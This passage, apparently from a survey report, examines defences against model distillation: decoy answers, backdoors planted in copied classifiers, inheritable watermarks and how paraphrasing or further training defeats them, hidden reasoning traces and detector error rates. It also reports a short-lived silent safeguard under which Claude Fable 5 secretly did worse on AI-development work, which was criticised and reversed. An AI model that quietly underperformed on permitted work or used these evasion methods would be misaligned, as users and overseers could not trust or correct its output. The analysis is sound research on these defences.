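A copier can also use another language model to rewrite the answers it has collected. Ngo and Chattopadhyay tested this on their own defence, which answers suspected copiers in distracting styles. An older paraphrasing tool did not repair the text, because it changed words and sentence order but left the digressions in place. A general-purpose model with 14 billion parameters did much better when told to remove irrelevant material and write plainly, and student models could learn easily from its versions. Answers with digressions, dead ends or jargon became especially useful after rewriting, apparently because they were long and detailed.

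The rewriting model in that test was slightly larger than the teacher. A copier who had such a model might have learned as much from that model's own solutions to school problems. Rewriting would matter more if a weaker model could clean up the answers of a much stronger one. That seems plausible, since removing a digression is easier than solving a hard problem, but this experiment doesn't test it.

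Paraphrasing can't restore reasoning that the provider has removed. Ma and colleagues tested their trace-rewriting defence against a copier who paraphrased the text and another who gave extra weight to the key parts of the reasoning. Both methods made the student model worse.

Ma and colleagues reported that the strongest version of the defence cut the student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, while the teacher's rose from 88.8% to 91.6%. Allouah and colleagues found a likely explanation for the student's fall in the traces that Ma and colleagues had published. The median length had dropped from 240 words to 2, and 72% of the rewritten traces had at most five words. The student's result is therefore mostly evidence that hiding the reasoning works.

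### The case for raising the cost

Defenders can reply that a defence may be worthwhile even if it can be broken. Ngo and Chattopadhyay present theirs as a cheap deterrent that makes copying more expensive. They also see an advantage over banning accounts, because a banned copier knows at once that it has been caught and can open a new account. A copier who receives altered answers may keep paying for them and discover the problem only after training a student. A careful copier could reduce that loss by first training a small student on a sample of the answers.

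To deter copying, the added cost has to be large compared with the copier's alternatives, such as training a model from scratch. Suppose a copier collects a million traces of 10,000 tokens each, at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. This costs $100,000, and asking every question twice costs another $100,000, which a serious competitor could afford. The extra queries may be a bigger problem than the extra money, because they give the provider twice as much activity to notice and may require more accounts.

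Product-of-Experts increased the time needed to generate GSM8K answers by 64%, and the provider would have to use it on every customer's queries. If copiers send one query in a hundred, the provider does extra work equal to 64 ordinary queries for every additional query that a copier has to send. A defence that alters only the answers to suspected copiers avoids most of this extra work, but only if the provider can identify copiers.

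These experiments may also not represent the systems that companies want to protect. The main teacher models had 7 to 12 billion parameters and answered mathematics problems with known solutions. The best commercial models do long programming and research tasks, on which a copier may have no easy way to tell good answers from bad ones. Their providers could alter outputs more subtly than by adding endless repetition, which copiers can easily delete.

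Some evidence comes from commercial models, but it concerns their normal outputs, not these defences. Allouah and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter student on reasoning text from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. It scored between 52% and 55% on GSM8K, compared with 3.4% when trained on only questions and final answers. On MATH it scored between 12% and 16%, compared with 11% from final answers. A small student can therefore learn a great deal about easy problems from commercial models' text, but results from a student this small are weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory could learn from the same text.

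## Decoys that identify a copy afterwards

A provider can try to make a copy recognisable instead of spoiling it. In the tutoring example, the provider would put the same faint mark in the solutions it sends to the company and to the copier. Both can have identical access because the company doesn't have to recognise the mark or filter it out. The provider only needs a secret that nobody else has, such as the key that determines the mark. Honey objects also depend on a secret, but here honest users don't need to know it.

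Copiers don't return decoys to the provider, so the provider has to question a suspected model and look for the mark in its answers. This requires access to the model, so a copier who keeps the copy private is unlikely to be caught this way.

### HoneypotNet

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. In *HoneypotNet*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in copies of image classifiers. A provider can't do this the usual way, by adding the trigger to some of the training pictures, because the copier chooses the pictures and takes only the predictions from the provider.

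Wang and colleagues relied on a weakness that image classifiers already have. Adding one small pattern can often push almost any picture into the same category. As with Shan and colleagues' trapdoors, a copy trained only on the original model's predictions can inherit this weakness.

The defence replaces the classifier's last layer with a "honeypot layer" and leaves the rest of the network alone. To train the new layer, the defender repeats three steps 30 times:

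1. It trains a small stand-in for the copy on the honeypot layer's predictions for public photographs.
2. It adjusts the trigger, a small square near the corner of the picture, until the stand-in puts pictures with the square into a chosen target category.
3. It adjusts the honeypot layer to match the original classifier on ordinary pictures and to give the target category for pictures with the square.

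The researchers tried five copying methods, each with 30,000 queries, on four classifiers. The trigger sent 57% to 92% of pictures to the target category. The table shows the results for the Knockoff Nets attack, including those for the least susceptible of the five network designs a copier might use.

| What the classifier sorts | Copy's accuracy, no defence | Copy's accuracy, HoneypotNet | Trigger succeeds, same design as original | Trigger succeeds, least susceptible design |
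|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 categories of small pictures | 83.0% | 82.3% | 59.4% | 51.7% |
| 100 categories of small pictures | 52.7% | 50.6% | 85.7% | 53.7% |
| 200 bird species | 61.3% | 60.0% | 78.3% | 65.5% |
| 256 kinds of object | 73.3% | 69.0% | 79.1% | 58.0% |

The backdoor also passed to copies trained only on the top label, with success rates of 79% to 92%. Training on labels alone had defeated most earlier defences that altered probabilities. The honeypot layer probably changes some of the labels for the copier's general photographs. A copier whose photographs resemble those of customers might receive fewer altered labels, but the experiments did not test this.

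The defence's effect on customers is hard to judge. Wang and colleagues say that it does not harm the service, but their main results give the accuracy of the copies, not of the defended classifier. The honeypot layer also responds to the trigger, so anyone who discovered the trigger could use it to fool the provider's own service.

Wang and colleagues propose two uses for the trigger, one of which is to prove ownership. The owner adds the trigger to pictures from other categories, sends them to a suspected copy and counts how many it assigns to the target category. They suggest treating more than about 10% as evidence of copying. Copies of the defended classifiers assigned between 52% and 93% of the pictures to the target category, and copies of undefended ones assigned below 2%.

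The gap is wide, but the comparison doesn't include classifiers that other people built independently. Those might also respond to the trigger, because it exploits a weakness that many classifiers share. When the researchers made the square larger than 6 by 6 pixels, it began to fool the original ten-category classifier, which had no backdoor. An owner who used too large a trigger might accuse someone who hadn't copied the model.

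The other proposed use, disrupting the copy, is much less convincing. The trigger has no effect until the copy receives a picture containing it. If the copier uses the copy only to sort private bird photographs, the owner can't send it pictures, and it works almost as well as an undefended copy. If the copier sells access, the owner can send pictures with the trigger, but only the owner's own queries will get wrong answers. The owner might still embarrass the copier by showing publicly that the copy has a backdoor.

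The copier could also try to find and remove the backdoor. On copies of the ten-category classifier, one standard tool failed to detect the trigger and another failed to remove the neurons responsible. But neither tool was designed for this defence. One that was might succeed, as happened with the trapdoors, which failed only against attacks designed for them.

### Marks that a student inherits

For language models, the mark is usually a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A common kind of watermark uses a secret key and the last few tokens to divide the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The teacher raises the probabilities of the green tokens. If the lists are equal in size, about half the tokens in ordinary text are green, and marked text has a higher share. Anyone with the key can recompute the lists and count the green tokens.

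Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, 2024) found that students trained on marked text develop a weak preference for the same green tokens. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers from another Llama model. With access to the student's weights, they could detect the mark even when only 5% of the training text carried it. The chance that an unconnected model would produce such a strong result was below 1 in 100,000. With only query access, they needed about 10% marked text and roughly 10,000 queries.

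Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, adapted antidistillation sampling to make the mark easier to inherit. Their version favours tokens that would make a student more likely to write green tokens after training, rather than ones that would make it worse. It gives each token the score

score = q × (G − L)

where q is the probability that a proxy student gives the token, G is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, and L is the total probability that the proxy gives to green tokens. The teacher then picks each token with a probability proportional to exp(log p / τ + λ × score), where p, τ and λ have the same meanings as in antidistillation sampling.

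Suppose the teacher and the proxy both give "so" a probability of 60%, "then" 30% and "perhaps" 10%, and only "then" and "perhaps" are green. L is 0.4, so the scores are −0.24, 0.18 and 0.06. If τ is 1 and λ is 5, a much weaker setting than in the experiments, the probabilities become 17%, 70% and 13%. An ordinary green-list watermark that picked green words equally often would give 17%, 62% and 21%. The new method gives more of the increase to "then", the more likely green word, which a student is also more likely to learn.

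### Testing for the mark

To test a suspected model, the provider collects n passages that all end in different pairs of tokens and has the model add one token to each. It then calculates g, the fraction of these tokens that are green. If the model has no connection with the key, each token has an even chance of being green, so g should be close to 0.5. The p-value is the probability that an unconnected model would score at least as high by luck. Xu and colleagues show that it is at most

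exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

| Tokens tested | Green tokens | Upper limit on the p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% | 0.45 |
| 10,000 | 52% | 0.0003 |
| 10,000 | 51% | 0.14 |
| 40,000 | 51% | 0.0003 |

A score of 52% green tokens is no evidence of copying in a sample of 1,000 tokens, but it is strong evidence in a sample of 10,000. If the excess of green tokens is half as large, the provider needs four times as many tokens. The provider also has to consider how many models it tests, because at a threshold of 0.0003, testing 3,000 unconnected models could produce about one false accusation.

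Xu and colleagues trained 100 students on marked answers to school mathematics problems and 100 on unmarked answers. In the most realistic setting, the provider could only query the student, and the student came from a different developer than the proxy. At a threshold that flagged none of the unmarked students, the test detected 55% of the marked ones, compared with 24% for an ordinary green-list watermark. With only 100 unmarked students, the actual false-positive rate at that threshold could be as high as about 3%.

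The teacher solved 67% of the problems at this setting and about 80% with a weaker mark, so the stronger mark lowered its accuracy by at least 13 points. Xu and colleagues expect providers to mark only the answers sent to suspected copiers, but then the provider has to identify suspects before it can collect evidence against them.

### Marks that leave the quality alone

Other watermarks avoid this drawback by leaving the token probabilities unchanged. They replace the random numbers that the model uses to pick tokens with numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding words. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) compares this to playing a board game with the digits of pi instead of dice. The moves still look random, but someone who knows the digits can check whether the players used them.

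Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from new Claude models worldwide, mainly to comply with a European Union law on labelling AI-generated content. It uses a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When Google tested the method on some Gemini traffic, users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked responses did not differ significantly. These watermarks are meant to identify AI-written text, but they can also pass to a student model trained on that text. Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) report in *TextSeal* that their own watermark of this kind survives distillation.

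Such faint marks are hard to find by counting tokens, so *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tests for them with decoy keys. The provider has the teacher answer a set of questions with the real key, then again with each of 999 decoy keys never used for customers. For each set of answers, the provider calculates the gradient that would make a small separate probe model more likely to give them. It does the same with the suspect's answers and removes the directions that unconnected models have in common. It then ranks the 1,000 keys by how closely their gradients match the suspect's. If the suspect were unconnected, the real key would rank first only one time in 1,000.

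Chang and colleagues tried this test on 1,200 student models of 24 designs, all trained on mathematical reasoning. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it detected 79% of the students when the mark depended on very little preceding text, and 45% when it depended on the longest stretch tested. An earlier test that counts tokens detected 29% and 1.3% in the same two cases. The new test needs about a million tokens from the suspected copy.

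The provider also has to guess what kind of questions the copier trained the student on. In a separate experiment with the longest stretch and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test caught 83% of students when it used questions from the same collection as their training data, 10% when it used easier school problems, and 4% when it used programming questions.

### What weakens a mark

Mixing marked text with other text dilutes the mark. Chang and colleagues' test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was marked, but detected over 90% of students once 75% was. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained students on text from two teachers with different marks, and each mark weakened the evidence for the other (*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*). When they added teachers but kept the total amount of text fixed, the marks became harder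 to detect, while the students remained about as capable.

Pan and colleagues also paraphrased the training text, and in 2024 Sander and colleagues trained marked students further on text written by people. The table shows how the p-values changed.

| What the copier does | Type of mark | p-value before | p-value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases the text | Green list | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Paraphrases the text | SynthID-Text | 10⁻²⁸ | 0.02 |
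| Mixes two teachers | Green list | 10⁻²⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| Mixes two teachers | SynthID-Text | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.003 |
| Trains the student further | Green list | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

After paraphrasing, the evidence remained strong for the green-list marks but became weak for SynthID-Text. Paraphrasing also made the answers less useful for training. Training on unparaphrased SynthID-Text answers raised one student's score on MT-Bench conversations from 2.6 to 4.2 out of 10, but paraphrased answers raised it only to 3.1. The researchers used an older paraphrasing tool, and paraphrasing with a modern language model might reduce the gain less. They also found a way to neutralise the mark in a trained student with almost no loss of ability.

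Further training can hide even a strong mark from a provider who can only query the student. Chang and colleagues trained marked students further on unmarked reasoning text, which made them slightly better at mathematics and reduced detection by queries to chance. A test using the students' weights still caught 95% of them at a false-positive rate of 1%. However, it also used the exact text the copier had trained on, which a provider might not be able to identify. Compression and reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, had little effect on detection.

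Other kinds of mark may be more durable. *Asking Back* (2026) marks the teacher's behaviour towards the user instead of its choice of words. In its experiment, paraphrasing users' questions reduced how often the teacher showed the marked behaviour from 91% to 60%. The experiment did not test the effect of a copier rewriting the answers.

### What a positive test proves

A very small p-value is good evidence that a model trained on marked text, but not that its developer took the text from the provider's API. A customer might publish Claude's answers on a website, and another developer might collect them for training. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* notes that marks stay in text when people copy and paste it. They can also appear in human work that Claude has only translated or proofread. As more providers mark their text, many developers will probably train on some of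 it without meaning to.

A more sensitive test makes this problem worse. A test that works when only 5% of the training text is marked might flag a developer who collected a few stray web pages, while one that works only when most of the text is marked is unlikely to. The provider could use a separate key for suspected accounts, since text with that mark would be less likely to reach the public web. Claude's watermark contains no information about the user, so Anthropic would need other evidence, such as account records, to show who collected the text.

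Mistakes in the test can also implicate a developer who never used marked text. If a suspect model copies a marked phrase from the question into its answer, the phrase counts as evidence even though the model didn't learn it in training. The 2024 study by Sander and colleagues found that unmarked models could get p-values below 10⁻³⁰ when such repetitions weren't excluded. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes a subtler error. The marking method favours passages whose most natural wording happens to be green, so an innocent model given those passages will predict green tokens too.

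The accuser may also be dishonest. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) reports that accusers who designed their own test inputs succeeded in making false claims against independent models, including Amazon's image-recognition service. *FIT-Print* (2025) points out that registering the inputs in advance doesn't solve this, because a dishonest accuser can register inputs that will produce false matches on models nobody has built yet. Statistical marks are safer if the provider has to choose its key at random and register it before the suspected model appears. Otherwise, the provider could try 1,000 keys and present the one that ranked first by luck.

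A negative result doesn't clear the suspect, who may have diluted the mark or copied a skill that the provider didn't test. Even after a correct positive result, the copier still has a working model. The students that Chang and colleagues failed to detect were mostly ones that hadn't learned the task, so a provider is most likely to detect a copy when the copying has succeeded. The provider can then use the evidence in a lawsuit or to justify closing accounts.

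## What AI companies and governments do in practice

The companies with the most capable models have published a lot about how competitors copy those models. Most of the defences they describe withhold information or block suspected copiers. Decoys play a smaller part, although US government agencies now recommend them.

### The reported campaigns

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Between them, the companies targeted Claude's reasoning, programming and use of software tools.

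The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. Anthropic therefore relied on evidence that linked the accounts to one another, such as shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In Moonshot's case, request metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff.

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the copiers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated requests from its other customers. If a provider sent decoys to all those accounts, people who had bought access for ordinary work would receive them too.

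Bans had little lasting effect. According to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, new accounts replaced the banned ones within hours. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's copying campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Other companies have reported similar activity. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. OpenAI warned US lawmakers that DeepSeek was using disguised methods to get around OpenAI's defences, as The Deep View reported in *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026).

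In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that had obtained hidden reasoning without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of four each, so a limit on prompts per account would not have caught the operation. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped it.

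OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a core part of this activity but, according to Johnson, published no technical evidence for the link. The companies hold most of the evidence about such campaigns and have a commercial interest in how governments respond. In April 2026, a White House memorandum accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying US models on an industrial scale. PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander".

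It is also unclear how much the copiers gained. US security agencies have since described distillation as the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, distillation helps a great deal with some abilities, especially ones a laboratory has no training process for, but most of it is fairly harmless processing of existing data. Each account could be true of different laboratories. A defender would want to know which abilities copiers gain most from, because the outputs that show those abilities are the most worth protecting.

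### Fake tools in Claude Code

Claude Code is a programming assistant that runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to Claude. On 31 March 2026, people noticed that Anthropic had accidentally published the program's readable source code. The blogger alex000kim found a setting in the code called ANTI_DISTILLATION_CC. When it is on, Claude Code asks Anthropic's server to add "fake tools" to the system prompt, the instructions that a model receives before the user's text.

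A tool is a program that the model can ask to have run. Claude can't open a file by itself, so the system prompt might describe a tool that takes a file's name and returns its contents. Claude writes a request in the required form, and Claude Code carries it out. A fake definition describes a tool that doesn't exist, and a student model trained on recordings of these exchanges may learn to request it.

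Fake tools differ from false answers because the customer wants a working program and doesn't need the list of tools, so the provider can falsify the list without falsifying the work. The main danger to customers is that the fake tools might distract Claude. Fake tools could also help identify a copy, since a rival's model asking for a tool that appears only in Anthropic's decoys would suggest that it had been copied from Claude.

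The code shows that Anthropic's engineers built a way to request these decoys in sessions of its own command-line program and that the company could switch it on or off remotely, but not that Anthropic had switched it on for many customers or that any copier trained on the results. Anthropic's server creates the fake definitions, and the leak covered only the program on the customer's side. It is also unclear whether the definitions would reach a copier's data, because the server adds them after the request has left the customer's computer. A recording would contain them only if the server sent them back or if they changed what Claude wrote.

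The code also contained a second defence, which withholds text instead of falsifying it. Claude often writes a few sentences between tool calls. The server can replace these with a summary and attach a signature that lets it restore the original on the next turn. Claude then continues from the original, while anyone recording the traffic gets only the summary. At the time of the leak, this worked only for Anthropic's own staff.

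Disclosing a decoy does not always make it useless. In the Tularosa experiment, professionals did no better after a warning about deception. But the leak revealed more than that warning did, because it showed the conditions under which Claude Code asks for fake tools. alex000kim thought a serious copier could find a way round both defences after about an hour with the source code, and that Anthropic's real protection was probably legal.

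The damage depends on what the leak exposes. If a watermark's key leaks, the provider can choose another and keep the same method for future text, but it has to design a new decoy if the old one worked only because nobody had thought to look for it. Leaks like this are one reason engineers usually assume that an attacker will eventually learn a defence's design.

### Official advice to alter answers

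Three US agencies have publicly recommended decoys: the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (September 2026), names Alibaba, StepFun, Z.AI and the three companies that Anthropic had accused. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens from US models since at least late 2024.

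They recommend that AI companies do three things. The first is to detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for example by looking for new accounts that immediately use their full subscription allowance. The second is to "subtly alter responses for suspected malicious distillation attempts" to make copying less useful. The third is to share information, because a campaign spread over several companies may look small to each of them.

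The agencies also say that copiers' systems automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks one. This is a reason to send copiers altered answers instead of blocking them. But the agencies say copiers also run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, so altered answers may not deceive them for long.

A copier can check for decoys simply by mixing in questions with known answers. Suppose a model normally gets 10% of these test questions wrong, and decoys raise this to 30%. With 40 test questions, the copier can tell the two cases apart about 95% of the time. Those 40 questions would be about 6% of the 670 exchanges per average account in Anthropic's February figures.

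If the provider raises the error rate only to 12%, the copier needs about 2,600 test questions for the same confidence. It would have to combine results from several accounts, and would then learn less about which of them the provider had flagged. But decoys this subtle also do less harm. Randomly reversing 2% of yes-or-no answers means a learner needs only about 9% more examples.

Other alterations may do more harm relative to how easily they are detected. Ding and colleagues' edits to reasoning traces lowered student models' scores without adding errors, so test questions that check only the final answer wouldn't reveal them. The copier could also check by training a small student model on a sample, but this is slower and requires a baseline for comparison.

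The second recommendation also relies on the first. According to the NSA, CISA and the FBI, some copiers use services that combine several companies' models and automatically hide user details, while others buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. Both practices hide the information a provider would use to decide who should get altered answers.

### Hiding the reasoning

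Decoys are still mostly a recommendation, but withholding reasoning traces is already standard practice. The argument for withholding them is that a student model learns much more from the full trace. In DistillGuard, removing the reasoning harmed a student more than any false answers did, although that test probably exaggerated the effect.

Anthropic has tested summaries on a much more capable student. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports that a student trained on full reasoning traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. When trained on summarised traces instead, it scored 71.8%. The difference of 43 problems is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of problems.

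A model that scores 71.8% is still very useful for programming. As in DistillGuard, how much the copier gained depends on the student's score before training. If the student started at 70%, summaries removed most of the benefit of copying, but if it started at 40%, the copier kept more than three-quarters of the gain.

OpenAI found a similar advantage for full traces in programming and defensive security work. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, reports that this advantage remained after the student models had a small amount of reinforcement learning. A copier without full traces may therefore not make up the difference with a small amount of further training.

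Hiding a model's reasoning trace protects it only if copiers can't extract the trace. In October 2026 Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated that copiers were collecting 90% to 99% less data because of new defences. A Reuters story in the Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), specifies that the figure refers to the reasoning tokens they extracted.

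One of these defences changes how the API handles Claude's encrypted reasoning. The customer's program receives this reasoning but can't read it, and sends it back with the next message so that Claude can continue from where it stopped. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the API now checks that the earlier conversation is unchanged when the reasoning comes back. The check applies to all accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, but on several other models it applies only to accounts opened since 31 August 2026, because copying is most concentrated among new accounts.

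Some models also accept encrypted reasoning only from the account that first received it, or from a linked account. This makes it harder for copiers to keep using collected material after a ban and protects private information if a customer's transcript leaks.

In the terms of secrecy theory, Claude's reasoning is an output whose useful part Anthropic can separate from the secret part. The customer needs Claude to retain its reasoning but doesn't need to read it. Anthropic can therefore keep the key to itself and doesn't have to decide which customers deserve one. A false answer can't be separated this way, because the customer has to read the answer to use it.

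Honest developers may still have to rewrite programs that shorten the early part of a long conversation or change the available tools midway. They can instead tell the API to discard the affected reasoning, but Anthropic warns that this can greatly increase the number of tokens Claude writes.

O'Shei objects more broadly that customers pay for reasoning tokens, and that when a model works on its own for a long time, its reasoning often shows the first sign that something has gone wrong. Without the reasoning, a customer may discover a mistake only after the model has deleted a file or sent an e-mail. A summary keeps some of this benefit, but the customer has to trust that it left out nothing important.

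A second defence screens requests for attempts to make Claude reveal its hidden reasoning. 许 reports that it works in two stages and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of requests. Anthropic has also closed tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and it tightens the limits on accounts that keep trying. On 24 September it resumed charging for requests blocked by safeguards with a false-positive rate below 0.1%.

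None of the defences 许 describes sends the copier false information. In February, Anthropic said it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying without making them worse for customers, which is also the aim of most research on altered text. The measured progress since then has come from access limits, detection and bans.

The estimate of 90% to 99% is based only on extraction that Anthropic can recognise, so a copier who found a new method would lower the count while collecting as much as before. It also covers only reasoning, not final answers, which copiers can still buy and train on. Anthropic says it has not yet seen a highly sophisticated, persistent attack on the new defences.

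OpenAI has published results from test attacks on its own models. O'Shei reports that attempts to extract reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. These tests avoid the problem of counting only recognised copiers, because the testers know about every attempt. The tests can still miss methods the testers haven't thought of. OpenAI learned of one such method from a real campaign.

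### How many suspects are innocent

Sending decoys only to suspected copiers requires a detector, and even one that seems accurate can flag many innocent requests. Suppose 1,000 out of 100,000 requests come from copiers. A detector that catches 90% of the copying flags 900 of these. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,000 innocent requests, that adds 990, so just over half of the flagged requests are innocent. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it wrongly flags 99, or about a tenth of all flagged requests.

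In general, if copying makes up a share *c* of requests, the detector catches a fraction *d* of it and wrongly flags a fraction *f* of everything else, then the innocent share of flagged requests is

f(1 − c) / [f(1 − c) + dc]

The table uses a detector that catches 90% of copying.

| Requests that are copying | Innocent share of flagged requests, 1% false positives | Innocent share of flagged requests, 0.1% false positives |
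|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 1% |
| 1% | 52% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 53% |

The rarer copying is, the more accurate the detector has to be, so a defence that deters copiers makes its own detector's flags less reliable. If copiers send 1% of requests, a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate is right about nine in ten of the requests it flags. If copiers give up and their share falls to 0.1%, the same detector is right about fewer than half.

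Screening in two stages can make a low false-positive rate practical. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* describes this arrangement for a different purpose, blocking harmful requests. A program that takes little compute screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. The first program can flag many harmless requests by mistake, because the system refuses a request only after the second program has checked it.

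Suppose the first stage catches 95% of copying requests and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones. Out of the same 100,000 requests, it passes on 950 copying requests and 4,950 innocent ones. If the second stage catches 95% of the copying requests that reach it and wrongly flags 2% of the innocent ones, it flags about 902 copying requests and 99 innocent ones. This is as good as the single detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate, and the expensive second-stage program has to examine only 5,900 requests.

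The same error rate would be harder to achieve when detecting copying in general. The detector that 许 describes looks for attempts to extract hidden reasoning, which ordinary customers have little reason to make. A copier who trains on final answers sends the same kinds of questions as the tutoring company, so the provider has to rely on patterns across accounts. Karchmer's theorem suggests that a careful copier could sometimes disguise even the pattern of its queries.

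An average false-positive rate also doesn't show which customers are wrongly flagged. They tend to be those whose work resembles copying, such as a company that sends thousands of similar questions. At the average rate of 0.1%, the detector would flag about ten of the tutoring company's 10,000 questions. The actual number could be much higher because all the questions have the same form.

### Blocking and deceiving

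If the provider refuses those ten questions, the company can see which answers are missing, and it rewords the questions or asks a teacher to write the solutions. It loses some time, and under a policy like Anthropic's it may also pay for the refusals. If it complains, that may help the provider correct the detector.

If the provider sends ten decoys instead, the company gets a complete set of solutions and may pass the false ones on to its pupils. Nobody complains because nobody knows the detector made a mistake. The provider would need people to review a sample of flagged requests to find out how often the detector was wrong. If a single flag marked the whole account as suspicious, the harm could spread from ten answers to all the company's later work.

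*Caliber* argues that decoys are gentler than a ban, which is more convincing when the decoys are slightly noisy scores than when they are wrong answers. A banned user can switch to another provider the same day, but a user who receives decoys may rely on them for months.

The provider still has some good reasons to deceive a copier it has caught. A copier can learn from a refusal which request gave it away. It can then vary that request slightly to search for a version that gets through, and automated systems can do this thousands of times. A slightly worse answer gives the copier much less guidance. A refusal also triggers the automatic rerouting that the US agencies describe, whereas a copier who hasn't noticed the decoys stays where the provider can watch it.

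许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue, on traffic of trillions of tokens, by turning copiers away, and that the company sees this loss as a reason other companies might do nothing. A provider that sends decoys keeps the revenue. This makes decoys attractive partly for a poor reason, because a company that earns money from flagged accounts has less incentive to find out which of them are innocent.

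Decoys may also help when the detector misses some of a copier's questions. Suppose a copier sends a million questions and the provider recognises 90% of them. If the provider refuses those, the copier still gets 100,000 good answers and can easily tell them from the refusals. If it sends decoys instead, those good answers are mixed with 900,000 spoiled ones. Ngo and Chattopadhyay found that student models performed markedly worse once at least three-quarters of their training answers were altered, so training on the whole mixture could be much worse than training on the good answers alone.

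Decoys lose their advantage over refusals when the copier can check the answers and discard the decoys. Their advantage is greatest on tasks where answers are hard to check, such as legal analysis or advice on a research plan. On those tasks, a wrongly flagged customer is also least likely to notice that an answer is false.

Anthropic briefly tried silent interference with a different group of users. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said in the system card, a technical description of the model, that Claude would be less effective at developing advanced language models and that users would not see when this happened. The methods included changing the prompt and adjusting the model's internal values, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defence does. Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

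The safeguard was meant to avoid helping competitors build powerful models, not to spoil the training data of people who copied Claude's answers. The objections to it also apply to decoys. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay written the day after the release, accepts that silence probably makes a safeguard harder to probe. But it points out that users can't report mistakes they can't see, and that the company could extend the safeguard without outsiders noticing. Safety researchers the essayist spoke to couldn't tell whether their work would trigger it, so they were very hesitant to use the model at all.

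A safeguard may affect only three requests in 10,000, but anyone whose work is close to the forbidden area has to wonder whether it caused each disappointing answer. The false-positive rate doesn't measure this doubt. Decoys against copying could create the same doubt among customers who send large numbers of similar questions, including some of a provider's biggest.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and made the safeguard visible. Flagged requests now go to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. One commenter on the essay was switched to Opus while checking the mathematics in a research paper. Opus's work was good enough that the commenter would not have known about the switch without the notice.

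Fable 5 had treated suspected distillation this way from the start. A copier can learn less from the weaker model's answers, and a customer flagged by mistake still gets an honest attempt at the question. Copiers also learn from the notice that they have been caught, a drawback Anthropic accepted so that it could tell its customers the truth.
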